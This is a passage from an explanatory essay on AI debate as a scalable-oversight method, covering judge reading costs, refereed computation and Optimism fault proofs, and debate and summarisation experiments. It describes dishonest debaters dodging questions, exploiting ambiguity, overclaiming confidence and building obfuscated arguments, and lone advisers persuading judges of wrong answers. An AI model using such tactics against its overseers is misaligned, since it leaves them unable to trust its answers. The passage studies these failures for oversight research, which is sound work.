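Finally, the method needs a debater that someone can copy. People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues proposed several substitutes for human debates. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected reply can return to the round where the term first appeared and continue from there. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back.

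In another design, each debater has a partner who waits outside. If Bob thinks Alice has changed her meaning, her partner reads the debate up to the original statement and answers the same question Alice did. Bob's partner guesses which answer came from Alice's partner, and Bob's team wins if that guess is right. A commenter noticed that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any team that expects to lose should use the challenge. Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler version, in which the partner answers in the debater's place. This encourages debaters to leave clear notes about what they mean.

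Cross-examination remains a subject of research. AISI lists it beside doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate in its call for work on better debate protocols.

### Concepts a copy can't explain in a sentence

Cross-examination works best on definitions. A copy of Alice can say that "displacement" refers only to the ice, but the judge still has to understand why this makes her argument fail. A judge who doesn't know that a floating object displaces its own weight in water may not see the flaw.

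Irving and colleagues think a judge can handle an unfamiliar concept if there are mechanical rules for using it, as in the functor example. The judge then checks that the debaters have followed the rules. But people often reason with concepts they can't reduce to rules. Even where a method exists, a debater may have to persuade the judge that it is sound. For instance, the judge might need to understand how probabilities work before combining several pieces of weak evidence.

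The judge's ability therefore matters. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for an answer without an opponent. On problems in code, logic and mathematics, debate did better when the AI judge was above a certain level of capability. Weaker judges benefit less, possibly because they lack background knowledge or reason less well.

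A debater can avoid an unfamiliar concept by spelling the argument out in simpler terms, but the argument can become much longer. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts' concepts let them make compact arguments that have no short equivalent for a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same problem for AI systems, where a computation may be short in a form an AI can judge but too long for the AI to feasibly write out in a form a human can judge.

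Suppose each step of an expert's argument is broken into ten simpler steps, and each of those into ten more. After five rounds, one step has become 100,000. The judge's path is only five levels longer and now ends at a claim in plain language. But if Alice has made a mistake, Bob has to find it among the 100,000 steps, and the concepts that let him see her conclusion was wrong may not help him find the false step.

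## The reading cost once context is counted

A judge who follows one path can ignore most of the argument tree, but still has to read the definitions that the claims on the path depend on. A simple model, with round numbers chosen for illustration, shows how much reading these definitions can add.

Suppose every claim is 40 words long, each claim has four subclaims, and the tree has ten levels below the root. The tree has 4^10 = 1,048,576 leaf claims, which come to about 42 million words. On one path, the judge reads all four subclaims at each of the ten levels, which makes 40 claims, or 1,600 words, not counting the root claim. At 250 words a minute, the leaf claims would take about 2,800 hours to read, and the path would take less than seven minutes.

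A path of this length is close to what the OpenAI debates allowed. Ten full rounds under the 2019 rules of Barnes and colleagues would contain 10,000 characters of arguments and objections, or roughly 1,700 words. Reading them would take about seven of the judge's ten minutes, leaving three for thinking and none for learning unfamiliar terms.

### Adding the definitions

Suppose each definition is also 40 words long. If one glossary of 50 terms covers the whole tree, it adds 2,000 words, however deep the tree is.

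The judge may also meet new terms on the way down. If there are three at each level, their definitions add 120 words per level, or 1,200 words over ten levels. A path twice as long needs twice as many definitions.

Definitions cost far more when they depend on other definitions. Suppose the leaf claim contains one unfamiliar term. Its definition uses three more unfamiliar terms, each of their definitions uses another three, and this continues for six further levels:

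1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,093 definitions

These come to about 43,700 words, or 27 times the length of the path. Reading them would take the judge nearly three hours. Understanding them would take longer, about 36 hours at two minutes per definition.

The table gives the judge's total reading, including the path:

| Definitions the judge needs | Words at depth 10 | Words at depth 20 |
|---|---|---|
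| None | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| A fixed glossary of 50 terms | 3,600 | 5,200 |
| Three new terms at each level | 2,800 | 5,600 |
| One term, with six further levels of definitions | 45,320 | 46,920 |
| One term, with as many further levels as the tree has | 3.5 million | 209 billion |
| *For comparison: all the leaf claims, without definitions* | 42 million | 44 trillion |

### When the saving survives

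Someone who read all the leaf claims would also need definitions, so a fair comparison counts them on both sides. If the same definitions serve the whole tree, six further levels of definitions reduce the saving at depth 10 from about 26,000-fold to about 930-fold. The saving still grows exponentially with depth, because each new level of the tree quadruples the number of leaf claims while the total length of the definitions stays the same. It also grows exponentially with a fixed glossary or a few new terms per level.

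The saving shrinks further if deeper trees also need deeper definitions, which could happen if the claims near the bottom are more technical. The judge's reading then roughly triples with each level. The number of leaf claims still grows faster, so debate reduces the reading about 13-fold at depth 10 and 210-fold at depth 20. But the judge would still have to read 3.5 million words at depth 10, so this saving has no practical value.

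Following one path of a debate saves the judge less than half the reading when the definitions are as large as the tree. With four new terms in each definition instead of three, ten further levels contain 1,398,101 definitions, or 56 million words. Reading these and all the leaf claims would take 98 million words, while a judge who followed one path would still read 56 million.

A large saving doesn't guarantee a manageable debate, either. Suppose every leaf claim needed a separate set of 1,093 definitions. The judge would then have to read about 46 billion words to check the whole tree, and debate would cut that by a factor of a million. But the judge would still need three hours to read the definitions for one leaf.

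### Definitions that serve more than once

The figure of 1,093 holds only if no definition appears twice, but technical terms often depend on the same underlying terms. Density and buoyancy both depend on mass and volume, for example. If all the terms at one level depend on the same three terms at the next, the six levels below the original term contain only 18 definitions. The judge then reads 19 definitions in total, or 760 words, which is less than half the length of the path.

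The judge may also know some of the terms already. A judge who knows every term in the bottom two levels can skip 972 of the 1,093 definitions, leaving 121 to read, or about 4,800 words.

A judge who decides many debates in one field needs to learn its terms only once. The 43,700 words come to 437 per debate over 100 debates, about a quarter of the path, and to 44 per debate over 1,000, roughly one definition. This favours specialist judges, but it helps less if the debates cover every subject people ask an AI system about.

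Repeated debates about the same question benefit most from this. In Li and colleagues' protocol, one debate may have only a small chance of exposing a false answer. Suppose any three of the four subclaims are enough to establish the claim above them, and Alice says that all four are true. Then ρ is 2, and over ten levels a debate is guaranteed only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer. A 95% chance takes about 3,070 debates, or 4.9 million words without definitions, which reduces the saving from 26,000-fold to less than ninefold. The true saving would be somewhat larger, because the same claims near the root would recur. The judge would also need to learn most definitions only once, so here the repetition adds more reading than the context does.

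### Several judges for one leaf

Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges may be better than one judge. *How to Avoid Debate* similarly suggests asking several people or rephrasing the question. If each judge is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right 99% of the time.

Five judges do five times the reading of one judge at any depth, so the saving stays exponential. But each extra judge adds much more reading once context is counted. If people could decide a leaf claim from its wording alone, each extra judge would read only 40 words. If they need the path and 1,093 definitions, each reads 45,320 words, and five judges read about 227,000 in total. Drawing new judges at random for each debate also means fewer of them have already learned the field.

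The five judges' mistakes may not be independent, either. If Alice writes a misleading definition, all five read it and may make the same mistake.

Irving and colleagues also consider playing every debate twice, so that each debater goes first once. This would remove any advantage from the order of play, but they note that the judge would have to absorb and judge twice as much information.

### Labels the judge can trust

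Context other than definitions also adds to the reading, because a claim that makes sense by itself has to restate whatever it depends on. If every subclaim in the model repeated all its ancestor claims, the path would grow from 1,600 words to 10,400. The extra reading would increase with the square of the depth, because deeper claims have more ancestors to repeat.

Barnes and colleagues avoided much of this repetition by letting debaters refer to passages by number. If each passage is 40 words long, three passage numbers and five words can replace about 125 words.

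Without reliable labels, the judge would have to check every quotation against the original, or Bob would have to use up his characters correcting misquotations. Software can make the labels reliable because it only has to compare text.

However, labels save more writing than reading. A judge who has forgotten a passage must look it up, and the passage may contain labels of its own. With three labels in each passage and six further levels, the judge could have to read 1,093 passages to understand one short claim. A character limit on each argument therefore doesn't limit how much the judge has to read. The rules would also need to limit how deeply labels can refer to other labels.

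A label fixes a passage's wording but not its meaning, so Alice could still switch between two meanings of "the iceberg" unless Bob cross-examined a copy of her.

### Judging three statements at a time

The judge might also cope by looking at only a small part of the debate at once. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge with a window of three statements out of 100. At 40 words per statement, that judge has to keep 120 words in mind instead of 4,000.

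This reduces how much the judge must remember, but not necessarily how much the judge must read. A judge who moves the window through the whole debate checks 98 groups of three and reads every statement. The reading falls to 120 words only if a debater can point to the one group that contains a mistake.

Each group must also contain everything the judge needs to check it. In Go, the current position is enough to decide whether a move is legal, apart from any rule against repeating an earlier position. In an argument, the debaters would have to keep restating earlier statements. Suppose statement 5 defines a term that statement 80 uses. The judge can confirm that the definition hasn't changed only if each copy appears in the same group as the previous one, so the debaters must repeat it at least every second statement. That takes 37 repetitions, or about 1,500 words. Ten such definitions would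 add nearly 15,000 words to a 4,000-word debate.

The debaters could use a label instead, but the judge would then have to look outside the window.

Small differences between statements can also add up. Suppose each statement gives an estimate 1% higher than the last, and the judge accepts differences of 1%. The judge would accept each step, even though the hundredth estimate is 2.7 times the first. A judge who compared those two estimates directly would notice the difference at once.

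Even rare errors of the kind Irving and colleagues feared from such a judge would matter if the judge had to check the whole debate. A judge who assessed each group correctly 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all 98 groups right in only 37% of debates.

### A referee who executes one step

For computer programs, researchers have built systems in which checking a single step does settle the dispute. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes one in which a client with a weak computer asks several cloud servers to run the same program. The client acts as referee and can work out the right answer as long as at least one server is honest.

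With two servers, a dispute goes roughly like this:

1. The servers report different results.
2. The referee asks each of them for a hash of the machine's state halfway through the run. A hash is a short string that a fixed procedure calculates from data of any length.
3. If the two hashes match, the servers first disagree somewhere in the second half. If not, they already disagree in the first half.
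4. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until the servers agree on one state and disagree about the next.
5. The referee executes that one step and sees which server is right.

Checking a run of a trillion steps takes about 40 rounds. The referee's saving depends on the honest server, which can always answer because it has run the whole program.

Canetti and colleagues built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs, tested it on live cloud servers, and found it practical, and efficient for both the client and the servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a method that takes only one round but works for a narrower class of computations. Li and colleagues cite this work as an earlier use of competing provers.

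The hash stops Alice from settling the details of a state later to suit herself, which she could do when the state was too large to describe. A typical hash is only 256 bits long, so on average about 2^999,744 million-bit states share each hash. But the hash is collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two states with the same hash, so once a server has given the hash of a state, it can't produce a different state that matches.

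### Seventy-three levels on a blockchain

Optimism's dispute system uses the same method to protect real money. Optimism develops software for blockchains (shared public ledgers) that process transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and report the results to it. The referee in a dispute is a program that runs on Ethereum. Computation there is expensive, much like a human judge's time, so having the referee repeat all the work would cost too much.

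Optimism's *Fault proofs reference* gives the standard settings. The tree of claims can be 73 levels deep, and the players use it in two stages:

- Down to level 30, they halve the ledger's history until they find a single block, or batch of transactions, whose result they dispute. Thirty halvings are enough for about a billion blocks.
- Below that, they halve the run of the program that processes the block. From level 31 to level 73 there are 42 halvings, enough for about 4.4 trillion instructions.

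At the final step, the referee executes one instruction. Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game* specifies that each claim is a 32-byte string. At that step, a player must supply the full record that one of these strings represents, and the referee rejects any record that doesn't match the string.

The referee needs very little context to execute the instruction. According to Base's *Cannon Fault Proof VM*, the entire state of the simulated computer that runs the program fits into 188 bytes. The active thread, the part of the program currently running, takes another 298 bytes. The memory has room for 2^64 bytes, but the 188 bytes contain only a single hash of it.

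Optimism's *Fault proof VM* describes a system that divides the memory into 32-byte pieces, hashes them in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing the results, through 59 levels, until one root hash remains. To prove what one piece contains, a player supplies that piece and 59 neighbouring hashes, one from each level. The referee uses them to recalculate the root and checks that it matches the original.

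Each proof takes 1,920 bytes, and an instruction needs at most two, one for the instruction itself and one for the contents of the memory it uses. With the machine's state, the active thread and a 32-byte hash that covers the other threads in its stack, the total is about 4,400 bytes, or roughly 700 words of English. Doubling the memory would add only 32 bytes to each proof.

Checking an instruction takes more data when it uses source material from outside the machine, such as part of an earlier block. A player has to post the whole item first, even though the machine reads at most eight bytes at a time. The player posts very large items in 136-byte pieces, and other players have 24 hours to challenge any mistake in how the pieces were hashed.

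The 73 levels also don't limit how many moves a dispute can contain. Optimism's *Fault proofs* notes that many people can answer the same claim in different ways, so one dispute may have many paths. Each move requires a deposit, which is meant to discourage pointless moves. The deposit rises from 0.08 ether (Ethereum's currency) at the top to 60 ether at level 73, and the deposits along a full path total about 691 ether.

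The game greatly reduces the referee's work, but the operators don't rely on it alone. New blockchains start with a version in which only a designated proposer and challenger can make moves, and a guardian can reject a game's result if something goes wrong.

### Why a hash can't replace a definition

Memory and definitions are both context, but the amount of reading they require grows very differently. The referee reads 59 neighbouring hashes for 59 levels of memory, while the judge reads 1,093 definitions for six further levels of definitions. The referee can skip the other branches because it only needs to know that they haven't changed, but the judge can't understand a definition without understanding the terms it depends on. Even if a hash proved that Alice quoted the right edition of a physics textbook, the judge would still have to read the relevant chapters.

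The referee does need one kind of background knowledge, the rules for executing each instruction. Engineers wrote these rules into the referee once, and it uses the same rules in every dispute.

Comparing hashes also locates a disagreement only if honest players always produce exactly the same states. Optimism's program is built to execute the same steps whenever it gets the same inputs. The simulated computer calculates its clock time and its "random" numbers from the number of steps it has executed.

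One honest expert may write "the water level rises" and another "the level of the water goes up" to mean the same thing. The two sentences have unrelated hashes, so comparing the hashes would suggest a disagreement where there is none. The comparison would also miss a real disagreement, because Alice's phrase "the iceberg" has the same hash whichever meaning she has in mind.

The final check is different too. A referee can execute an instruction because its rules cover every case. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues count queries, they similarly assume that everyone knows the circuit. *How to Avoid Debate* points out that classical proof systems need a computation with a precise mathematical definition. Nobody can write down the rules a person uses to judge whether an argument about an iceberg is sound.

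Hashes could still help with the part of the context that is only text. Before the debate starts, Alice could write out all 1,398,101 claims in the model's tree, along with her definitions, and publish a single root hash. When Bob disputes a claim, software could use about 21 neighbouring hashes to confirm that Alice hasn't changed its wording. The judge wouldn't have to read the hashes, but would still have to read the claim and the 43,700 words of definitions needed to understand its terms.

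## Experiments in which judges saw only part of the case

In the earliest debate experiment, Irving and colleagues (2018) had two programs argue about which digit a picture showed. The judge, an image classifier, saw only a few of the picture's pixels.

A judge needs almost no context to understand a pixel, which has only a position and a brightness. Neither debater can misreport these, and they stay the same whichever digit the pixel supports. The judge did need to know what handwritten digits look like, but it had learned this from several million training examples before the debates began.

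### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained the judge to name the digit from six random pixels outside the black background. It was right 59.4% of the time, compared with 48.2% for a judge trained on four pixels.

The debate worked like this:

1. Both debaters see the whole picture. One has to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one.
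2. Each debater names a digit.
3. They take turns revealing one pixel that isn't black, until the judge has seen six (or four).
4. The judge scores the two named digits, and the digit with the higher score wins.

Irving and colleagues played a separate debate for each of the nine possible lies, and the honest debater had to beat all nine. They also tried a version without the second step, in which the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. The table shows how often the true digit won, averaged over who moved first:

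| Pixels the judge sees | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar doesn't commit to a digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Four pixels from a debate helped the judge more than six random ones. This is a saving if effort is counted in pixels, but the experiment tested debates of only two lengths, too few to show whether the saving grows exponentially.

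The commitment matters because it limits what the honest debater has to disprove. Suppose the picture shows a 5. If the liar hasn't named a digit, the revealed pixels have to make 5 look more likely than all nine alternatives. Pixels that rule out an 8 may still fit a 3 or a 6, and the liar can switch to whichever looks best. Once the liar has named 8, the honest debater only has to distinguish a 5 from an 8, and can save other pixels for a debate against a 3. Alice's stated counts restricted her in the same way in the prime debate.

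Most of the successful lies were 8s and 9s. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule against revealing black pixels. Without that rule, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, which would show that the stroke was missing.

The judge looked at six pixels to reach its verdict, but the debaters used about 60,000 of its judgments to choose their moves. For each of the six moves, a search program tried 10,000 continuations and had the judge score the results. Nobody could ask a human judge that many questions, so debaters facing a human would have to predict the judge's answers.

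### One adviser instead of two debaters

Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels, so their figures don't show whether the judge needed two debaters or just someone to choose good pixels. The post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* tests this in a later version of the experiment. The researchers divided each picture into 36 cells and showed the judge four. In consultancy, one adviser chose all four cells to support its answer. In debate, the adviser chose two and an opponent chose the other two.

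On MNIST, the judge was right 60.6% of the time when it saw random cells. When it saw the best four cells for each picture, it was right 99.2% of the time, as often as a classifier that saw the whole picture. But an adviser who only wants to be believed may choose four cells that make a wrong answer look right.

The opponent helped when the judge had trained only on random cells. Across six sets of pictures, a debater playing perfectly gave the right answer 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often than a perfect lone adviser. But debate was never more than 2.9 points better than averaging the judge's scores over every possible choice of four cells, which requires no skill in choosing evidence.

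Debate's advantage over consultancy largely disappeared when the researchers trained the judge on the cells that advisers and debaters choose. On MNIST, a judge who also knew the proposed answers was right 94.4% of the time with one adviser and at most 94.1% with two debaters. The researchers concluded that the opponent had mostly kept the adviser away from rare combinations of cells that fool a judge who hasn't been trained on them.

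This makes the 2018 result weaker evidence for the claim about one path, because a lone adviser might have improved the judge's accuracy about as much. But pictures may be unusually easy for methods without an opponent. Random parts of a picture usually suggest the right answer, while random lines from a book, according to the post, seldom help with a specific question.

### One pixel and a conversation

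Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game in ordinary language. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles on a blank copy of the picture, but each can reveal only one pixel.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, the top or bottom of the rectangle would also be green. They continue until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals it.

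The debaters rarely need to use their pixels. If Alice states a pixel's colour and Bob doesn't reveal that pixel, the judge can assume she is telling the truth, because Bob could have won by exposing a lie.

Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they played it only informally and published no success rate. The judge checks at most two pixels, which is an enormous saving, but once the debaters use words, the judge also has to follow their whole conversation. For example, a green pixel means nothing unless the judge knows what the debaters said about eyes and grass.

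### One step of an argument about a film

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought tested whether people could judge part of an argument without seeing the rest. The arguments were about Roger Ebert's film reviews.

An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

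Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence shown. For example, one judge might see a subclaim and its quotations, while another saw the root claim and its subclaims and had to assume that the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step. The whole argument passed only if every step passed.

The researchers compared these arguments with two simpler versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim, and at depth 1 they also saw quotations but no subclaims.

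| Depth | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

The main analysis covers 49 argument trees, but the counts for depths 0 and 1 include two more. A rule that rejected every claim would have had an accuracy of 0.51, which means that much of the method's accuracy comes from rejecting false claims. At depth 2, the method also rejected more than half of the true claims. Ought says the results don't show whether depth 2 is really better than depth 1.

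Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, and chose a different one for each depth. At depth 2, the chosen rule rejected a step if roughly the lowest of the judges' estimates was below 23%. When they used the median estimate and a 75% threshold instead, accuracy fell to 0.55.

The rule mattered so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was usually above 50%, even for claims the experts had written to be false.

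### Evidence scattered through a review

Judges accepted some false claims because quotations from the review supported them, even though the full review did not. One claim said that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which could describe teenagers. But the reviewer meant immature adults, and elsewhere the review mentioned that one of them had graduated from college.

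A reader of the full review would have known this, but the second expert could quote only 200 characters to show it. In some cases, 300 characters would have been enough. In others, the evidence was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

It was even harder to show with quotations that evidence was missing. Another claim said the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the politics was why. In fact, the reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice this gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations.

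An opponent allowed to write "nothing here says the reviewer liked the politics" might have exposed the problem in one sentence. Ought proposed letting the second expert make claims too, but hadn't tried it. The failures are therefore clearer evidence of the limits of short quotations than of the limits of judging one step.

Conversely, true claims failed when they were based on passages whose overall effect no short quotation captured. For example, a review can praise a film over two paragraphs without calling it good in any one sentence.

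### Thirty-two judgments for a small tree

Ought didn't test whether following one path saves effort, because people judged every step. The 49 depth-2 trees had 207 steps and received 1,552 judgments, or about 32 per tree.

The method also required more reading than going through the full reviews would have. Judges saw up to 600 characters of evidence for a root claim and 400 for a subclaim. With seven or eight judgments per step, this comes to about 14,000 characters per tree, nearly three times the length of a 5,000-character review. One judgment per step would have required about 1,900 characters, but the judges disagreed too much for a single judgment to be reliable.

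If a debater had picked one subclaim to examine, the judges would have decided two steps instead of about four. With the same number of judges per step, they would still have read about 7,500 characters in total. An exponential saving can't show up in a tree with only two levels. At this size, the main benefit of Ought's method is that no single person has to read much.

### Physics debates in ten minutes

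In 2019, people at OpenAI debated physics puzzles, starting with free-form debates with statements of up to 350 characters. Barnes and colleagues planned to show the transcripts to online workers. They would compare the workers' verdicts after reading a debate with their guesses before reading anything, and with their verdicts after reading a single explanation of a right or wrong answer.

They gave up this plan, partly because the workers rushed. Better judges, who could question the debaters, were still unreliable after about an hour.

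The judges struggled partly because the dishonest debater could avoid the point. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether uneven density would change the answer. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a different question. The judge then had to remember which questions still needed answers, while the debaters repeated their most persuasive points.

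Barnes and colleagues then set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts in ten minutes. They chose a high target because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, and because it was quicker to test than a small difference between two methods. They introduced structured rounds, in which the judge decided a narrow dispute instead of weighing two long stories, and the dishonest debater could no longer simply change the subject.

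The judges were also told to assume that one debater was completely honest, so any clear lie settled the debate. This made their work easier, because looking for one lie can take much less effort than assessing the overall strength of both sides.

The structure created new problems, including the ambiguous wording in the iceberg debate. A dishonest debater could also keep returning to the same question, so that the path never reached a claim the judge could decide. Barnes and Christiano addressed this by taking away a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next branch.

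Another difficulty was that a single verdict can reward overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. In the 98% of cases where the claim turns out to be true, the dishonest debater looks slightly better. Barnes and Christiano replaced winning and losing with a score that heavily penalizes the rare mistake. Honest debaters then score better over many debates, but the overconfident debater will usually still come out ahead in any one debate.

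By the end of 2020, the researchers were also selecting judges who could follow an argument but didn't already know the subject. Judges had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

Barnes and colleagues thought the later rules helped, but they published no accuracy figures for the structured debates and didn't report meeting the target. They also hadn't solved the problem of obfuscated arguments. The physics debates therefore show that structure can fix some problems with free-form debate, but not that a judge can get reliable answers in ten minutes.

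### Summarising a book piece by piece

OpenAI saved far more human time with a method that had no opposing debater. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. It summarised short passages first, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. An average book had about 200 passages, and most books took three more rounds of summarising after the first.

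People trained the model by writing summaries and comparing pairs of summaries it had produced. For a passage at the bottom, a labeller needed about 2.5 minutes to read the text and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. With three comparisons per passage, each took 1.8 minutes on average. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, which would take nearly seven hours to read at 250 words a minute. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting feedback on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per judgment.

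Most of each tree could also go unjudged. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, and on the summary that combined them, did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. This worked because the tasks in a tree were much alike, so skill at summarising one chapter carried over to the next. But in a debate, the path is supposed to show whether one particular answer is right.

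However, people had to read whole books to find out whether the summaries were good. Two labellers read each of 40 popular novels and other books from 2020 and rated the summaries. The best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 just over 5% of the time, but on average they were much worse than those written by people.

The summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries of individual pieces, because mistakes built up from level to level. Labellers compared each summary only with the text it summarized. Above the bottom level, that text consisted of other summaries, so a labeller could approve a summary that repeated a mistake from the level below.

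One such mistake came from a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* where someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues did supply summaries of earlier passages as context, but these couldn't help when the meaning depended on later text or on details the summaries had left out.

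Wu and colleagues were also concerned about themes that build up gradually, such as a growing resentment between two characters. Each sign may be too small to include in a chapter's summary, so the theme disappears even if every summary is reasonable. They considered letting labellers consult the original text, but the models available then could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Later models can read a whole novel at once, but a person judging their work still needs hours to read it.

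The tree makes some mistakes quick to check. A reader who doubts the marriage proposal can trace it from the final summary down to the original passage. Under the paper's length limits, this means reading at most about 7,000 tokens, roughly a seventeenth of the book's 120,000 or so. But this works only for something the summary mentions. To discover that the summary has left out an important theme, the reader has to know where to look or have someone point it out.

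### Recursive debate since 2025

Few recent experiments have had AI debaters follow one path and a judge decide only the leaf. In the clearest example, a study by Guan and Hou, language models produced subclaims that drifted away from the root claim. A stronger language model checked the leaf claim at the end of each path several times and took a majority vote.

Training didn't produce a useful debate. In the main experiment, Bob's probability estimates were right only about 60% of the time and didn't clearly improve. In the debate that Guan and Hou print, his estimates stay close to 50% at every level, although he could read the passage the question was about. Alice's behaviour hardly changed during training.

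Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what the models can learn from them. They argue that scale isn't the only problem, but their evidence is limited because their models were small and they kept the trees shallow to save computing time. We also can't learn much from the experiment about a weak judge's effort, because the model that judged the leaves was stronger than the debaters.

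Narrowing a dispute to one step has worked much better when the referee is a computer. *Verde* (2025) describes a system for disputes between two parties who report different results from training the same AI model. The referee finds the training step where they diverge, then the first operation in that step that gives different results. Checking that operation instead of the whole step can cut the referee's computation and communication about a hundredfold. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one of Canetti and colleagues' protocols for such disputes is in commercial use.

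Researchers working with language have often stopped limiting the judge to a single path. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a design in which the judge evaluates the entire argument and doesn't have to focus on one crucial point. The researchers expected this to make debate less fragile, but they also expected that some questions would take an enormous amount of effort to settle and that others might be impossible to settle.

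A judge may not need the entire argument, though. Elasky and colleagues also tested debates with only opening statements. With their more capable models, these worked as well as full debates, and both did better than consultancy. With less capable models, consultancy sometimes worked best when the adviser gave only an opening statement, because judges who saw the full consultancy were much more likely to agree with a wrong answer. Leaving out the rebuttals reduces the judge's reading without an argument tree, but only by the length of the rebuttals.

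## Experiments in which judges read the whole debate

In most debate experiments, the judge reads all of a short transcript. The researchers then compare the judge's accuracy with that of judges who had no debate or who heard from only one adviser.

This design can show whether debate improves verdicts, but not how the judge's effort grows with the size of the argument. Suppose judges are right 84% of the time after reading 1,000 words. That result doesn't show whether they would need 1,200 words or 10,000 to be equally accurate on an argument ten times larger.

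The experiments are more informative about context, because their judges lack different things.

### Two gaps between judge and debater

A judge who hasn't read a story can't tell whether its captain survives. The debaters have read it, and they can close this information gap by quoting a single sentence.

Now suppose the judge can see every line of a computer program but can't tell whether it works. Quoting the program would add nothing. A debater can narrow this understanding gap by explaining the program in terms the judge can follow, or by pointing to something the judge can check, such as an input on which the program fails.

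Closing an understanding gap can take far more reading, because one definition may depend on many others.

### Judges who couldn't read the story

The early experiments with people used an information gap. In 2022, Parrish and co-authors asked people hard questions about long stories they didn't have time to read. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve their accuracy.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the stories from the judges altogether. Their 19 debaters and judges included 12 members of New York University's debating team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consultancy, in which an adviser argued for the wrong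 answer half the time.

The judges decided when to stop, and each extra round took 0.05 points off their logarithmic score. A judge who had put 80% on the right answer would have to raise that to about 83% to offset the penalty for one more round. Sessions averaged about 1,000 words and the stories about 5,000. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text.

The judges therefore read about a fifth as much as if they had read the story. But we can't tell from this how much they would have to read in a debate about a novel. Some judges also ended the debate too soon. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, which left the debaters no chance to respond to the judge's final reasoning.

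Khan and co-authors (2024) used language models as debaters and again hid the stories from the judges. Their human judges reached 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, which suggests that the debaters helped partly by finding the right passages.

Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and co-authors tested weak AI judges on tasks with no hidden text, including mathematics, code and logic. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks and was little better than having the judge answer alone.

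### Eleven minutes on a contested claim

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on subjects where people already have strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite, debated for three rounds, and the judge could ask them questions.

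| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (448 sessions) | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy (448 sessions) | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Consultancy did badly because a lone adviser could talk judges out of correct answers. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% kept it. Debate had a clear advantage of 15 percentage points among judges with mainstream views, but its advantage among sceptics was about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

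Each session took about 11 minutes, so the 448 debates took about 82 hours. The judges reached about 31 more correct verdicts after the debates than with their quick first guesses, or one more for every two hours and 40 minutes of judging.

The gap between debaters and judges was mostly in information, since the debaters had sources that the judges hadn't read. But the debaters' most common tactic was to present conflicting evidence. A judge can learn from a citation what a study found, but also needs some understanding of how such studies work to decide which of two conflicting ones to believe.

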